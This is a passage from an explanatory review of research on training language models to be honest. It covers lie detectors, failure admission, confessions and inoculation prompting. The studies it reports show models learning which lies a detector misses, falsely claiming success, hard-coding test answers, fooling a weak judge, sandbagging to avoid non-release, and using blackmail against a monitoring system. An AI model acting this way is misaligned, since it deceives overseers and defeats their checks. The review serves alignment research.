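Cundy and Gleave studied this kind of adaptation on a larger scale in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025). Their detector uses a model's internal activity to flag likely lies for the raters. They built 65,000 examples, each with a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, a company's log records that its app recommended unsuitable content to underage users. The chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened, and the deceptive answer is that nothing has.

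A simulated rater valued an undetected lie at 2 points, the truth at 1 and a detected lie at −1. If the detector catches a share t of lies, the average lie earns

2 × (1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t,

which is less than the truth earns whenever t is above one third. By this calculation, even a poor detector should make honesty pay, as long as the generator cannot tell which lies will get through.

During reinforcement learning, the generator wrote several answers to each question and learned from their scores. When the detector caught less than about 70% of lies, more than 85% of the trained generator's answers were deceptive, and nearly all of these passed the detector. When the detector caught 95% of lies, about 8% of the answers were deceptive.

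Cundy and Gleave found two other ways to keep the generator honest. Direct preference optimisation kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates, probably because it learns from a fixed set of answers, so the generator has little chance to learn what the detector misses. A strong penalty for drifting from the starting model also worked, even with a detector that caught only about 70% of lies. However, the starting model was already honest, so staying close to it preserved that honesty.

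A more sensitive detector also raises more false alarms. Moving the threshold so that the detector caught about 91% of lies instead of 68% increased false alarms from 0.1% to 1% of honest answers. That increase seems small, but it comes from a single dataset where every lie contradicted a document in the prompt, and the largest model had 8 billion parameters. Cundy and Gleave are unsure what would happen with larger models, because detectors are more accurate on them but the models may also learn to deceive from fewer undetected lies.

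A detector also works only if the model's internal states differ between lies and honest answers. Wen and colleagues' probe found no such difference in the errors that RLHF had made more convincing. If a generator has no internal sign that its answer is wrong, this kind of penalty cannot discourage that answer.

### Admitting failure can depend on chance

Developers who cannot stop a generator from failing may still want it to report its failures. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, tested whether a model taught to do this continues to do so after reinforcement learning that rewards only success. Their main task was an arithmetic puzzle in which the model combines four numbers to reach a target. They used examples to teach a small Qwen model to report its failed attempts, then trained it with a reward that depended only on the solution, not on the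 report.

They repeated this training 20 times with different random seeds. The finished models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. In the remaining failures, they stopped without comment or presented a wrong answer as correct. These false claims of success made up between 9% and 28% of all failures.

Tiny differences could produce this spread. In one test, Feng and colleagues kept the seed and the data the same and changed only how the computer split up its calculations, which affects rounding. The rate of admission varied from 19% to 85%. In another, they saved a model halfway through training and continued from that point ten times. The ten resulting models admitted between 11% and 88% of their failures, although this was the widest spread in eight such tests.

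The average rate hardly fell, from 68% before reinforcement learning to 63% after it. Training for success therefore let the habit drift but didn't reliably teach the models to hide their failures. A polite phrase unrelated to failure, "Thanks for the question", drifted too. When nothing determined its use, it appeared in anywhere from none to 90% of answers, depending on the run. When a marker in the prompt determined its use, 19 of 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly at the end.

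This experiment also counts against the strong claim about evaluators. The checker assessed only the solutions, so it never approved a false report, yet some runs ended with models that often claimed success after failing. Better assessment of the solutions would not have prevented this, because someone had to decide that the reports mattered and include them in the training.

Feng and colleagues did this indirectly, by penalising the model for drifting from its starting point on failed but properly formatted answers. In the small model, the standard deviation of the admission rate fell from 0.19 to 0.09, but the model solved fewer puzzles. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the share of failures falsely claimed as successes fell from 27% to 14%, and the model solved slightly more puzzles. Like Cundy and Gleave's penalty, this one preserves behaviour that the starting model already has.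 It may be unnecessary for some models, since smaller experiments with Gemma and Phi did not show such a large spread in admission rates.

Developers can also teach honesty from examples, but it's hard to know what the model has learned. Casademunt and colleagues trained censored Qwen models on conversations designed to make them honest, and used an ordinary chat dataset as a control. Training on the control data also produced high honesty scores. The effect almost disappeared when DeepSeek rewrote the answers in that dataset, so the models may have picked up the original answers' view of the world rather than a general habit of honesty. Later training can also undo honesty. *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2025) describes a method for restoring honesty damaged by training on question-answering.

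### Rewarding confessions

A more direct approach is to reward the model for admitting what it did wrong. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that writes a separate confession after its answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed them and notes any doubts. A separate reward model scores only the confession, and that score doesn't affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheats therefore keeps the reward for its answer and gets additional reward for admitting that it cheated.

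In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction without confessing in 4.4% of cases on average. OpenAI defines this figure as a share of all cases, so the share of violations that went unreported must be higher. If the model broke its instructions in half of all cases, for instance, about 9% of violations would have gone unreported.

OpenAI also trained a model with a judge that was bad at counting. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whatever its length, and the judge often accepted this. The same judge scored the model's confessions. But while the judge got worse at catching bad answers, the confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly every violation.

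Confessions report bad behaviour but don't prevent it, and OpenAI presents the method as a proof of concept. Most of the violations they missed came from genuine confusion, when the model had not recognised its mistake or the instructions were ambiguous. The method is therefore more promising for detecting deliberate shortcuts than for detecting errors that the model treats as correct answers.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu et al., 2026) reports that further training made full admissions more common in most follow-up tests, but apparently less common in a test of sandbagging, which means doing badly on purpose. In that test, the model was told that scoring above 50% would prevent its release. In most of the cases where it did not fully confess, it admitted giving wrong answers but did not say that it had done so to stay under the limit.

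### Asking for the bad behaviour

Inoculation prompting keeps the flawed training data and changes the instructions that go with it. Developers ask for the bad behaviour during training and remove the request afterwards. The method acts on the model and is related to psychological inoculation only in name.

Two teams described inoculation prompting in October 2025. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model on Spanish answers written in capital letters, but wanted it to learn only the capitals. They added the line "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts. When they removed the line after training, the model answered in English, often in capitals. The researchers suggest that the line makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. In their tests, an instruction that did not describe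 the unwanted behaviour had little effect.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, used the method on faults that a weak evaluator would miss. They trained a Qwen model on programs that passed a visible test by hard-coding the expected answer. The training prompts asked for code that works only on the given test. With two of the four inoculation prompts they tried, the model wrote correct programs more often after training than before, even though every training example hard-coded the answer.

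They also tested sycophancy. In every training example, a user proposed a correct answer to a mathematics problem, and the model praised the user and confirmed the answer. The model still learned to confirm wrong answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had suggested that sycophancy could arise in this way when most users are right. Stating in the training prompts that the user's solution was correct usually reduced the problem, presumably because it gave the model a reason to agree that did not apply to other users.

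Inoculation is sensitive to wording. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". Developers must also know the unwanted behaviour in advance. Inoculation made two of six models more likely to misbehave when asked to, and preliminary tests suggested that the protection weakens with longer training.

Wichers and colleagues trained only on fixed examples. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) tested reinforcement learning on coding problems with incorrect tests, which a model could pass only by cheating. A Llama model that learned to cheat also behaved worse in unrelated situations, such as one where it could use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system. When the training prompt described cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but in those other situations it behaved about as well as models that had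 never cheated. This agrees with an earlier result from Anthropic. Jose and Stastny also cite another team's replication, which found no measurable benefit.

The researchers then tried to teach the same lesson before the model learned to cheat, by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that described cheating as a useful way to find faults in tests. The model spoke favorably of cheating, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it behaved worse than a model that had never seen the documents, so its stated opinion was a poor guide to how further training would affect it.

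### When the behaviour returns

A model may stop misbehaving when the prompt that requests the misbehavior is removed, but it keeps the ability, and other prompts can bring the behavior back. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models cheated almost every time with the inoculation prompt and almost never without it.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4.1 on confidently wrong answers to trivia questions, with a prompt that asked for obviously incorrect answers. They then asked it unrelated questions that can reveal harmful attitudes. When these questions came with the training prompt, 11.6% of replies were misaligned if the model had been trained on its own wrong answers, and 21.6% if it had been trained on another model's. In the model trained on its own answers, similar prompts and prompts that asked for correct answers did not trigger misaligned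 replies.

Other cases were less reassuring. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with ordinary data. Without inoculation, the models identified themselves as Hitler 31% of the time when a question had the same format as those 90. With inoculation, most rarely or never did. But when the inoculation prompt was present, the rate was close to 100%, and even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters could make them do so.

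Later studies found the same weakness. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested a related method that marks the bad examples with an invented word, and found that cues resembling the training prompts raised the misalignment score from 0.21 to as much as 0.51. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a prompt is most likely to revive a behaviour when it puts the model into an internal state like the one it was in during training. Similar wording was a weaker predictor, so developers may not recognise a dangerous prompt by reading it. As a possible fix, *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) proposes adding the inoculation prompt only to examples that show the unwanted trait and giving the clean ones a variety of other prompts.

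### Who checks the constraint?

A general objection to penalties and detectors is that each is another evaluator, which training can exploit just as it exploits human raters and AI judges. In the agreement example, 30% of the base model's replies agree. Suppose 24% agree openly and 6% agree by implication, through the selection of points they mention. Suppose also that a detector recognises only open agreement, and developers apply the penalty of 0.5 to whatever it recognises.

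| Strength of optimisation (β) | Open agreement | Implied agreement | Total agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24% | 6% | 30% |
| 4 | 17% | 32% | 49% |
| 8 | 6% | 78% | 83% |

The penalty helps somewhat, since without it total agreement would be 76% at β = 4 and 96% at β = 8. But according to the developers' detector, sycophancy has fallen from 24% to 6%, when it has actually risen from 30% to 83%. Shapira and colleagues expect this kind of problem because users often imply their beliefs, and replies can endorse those beliefs through selective framing.

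Barak and colleagues accept that a model could fool the judge of its confessions, but argue that a narrow question may be easier to judge reliably than overall quality. For example, a model might face a hard coding problem where an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing and a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the judge, so the trick has the higher expected reward. When the model then has to confess, a false denial might also fool the judge half the time. But the model can point to the exact line where it cheated, and if the judge confirms such admissions more than half the time, confessing has the higher expected reward, even though the judge is easy to fool.

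The word-counting experiment is the best evidence for this reply, because the same weak judge failed at the broad task and succeeded at the narrow one. However, only admissions are easy to check. When a model says it did nothing wrong, the judge has to search the whole answer for faults, which is the original problem. A model that could predict which denials the judge would believe would have much less incentive to confess. Cundy and Gleave's generators similarly learned which lies their detector would miss. That detector also answered a narrow question, so a narrow check is not enough if it misses a large share of lies and the generator can keep trying.

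A narrow check also covers only the fault it was built for. Barak and colleagues point out that a model might honestly answer every question developers ask but reveal nothing about problems they did not think to ask about. A penalty for drifting from the starting model is broader, because developers do not have to list the behaviours it should preserve, but it also preserves the starting model's faults.

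Inoculation prompting avoids part of the objection. Developers have to describe the bad behaviour, but they do not need a detector that finds it in each output, so there is no score for the generator to exploit. They still need to check whether the method has worked. Dubiński and colleagues' models looked well behaved in standard tests, and the remaining problem appeared only when the researchers made the test prompts resemble the training data.
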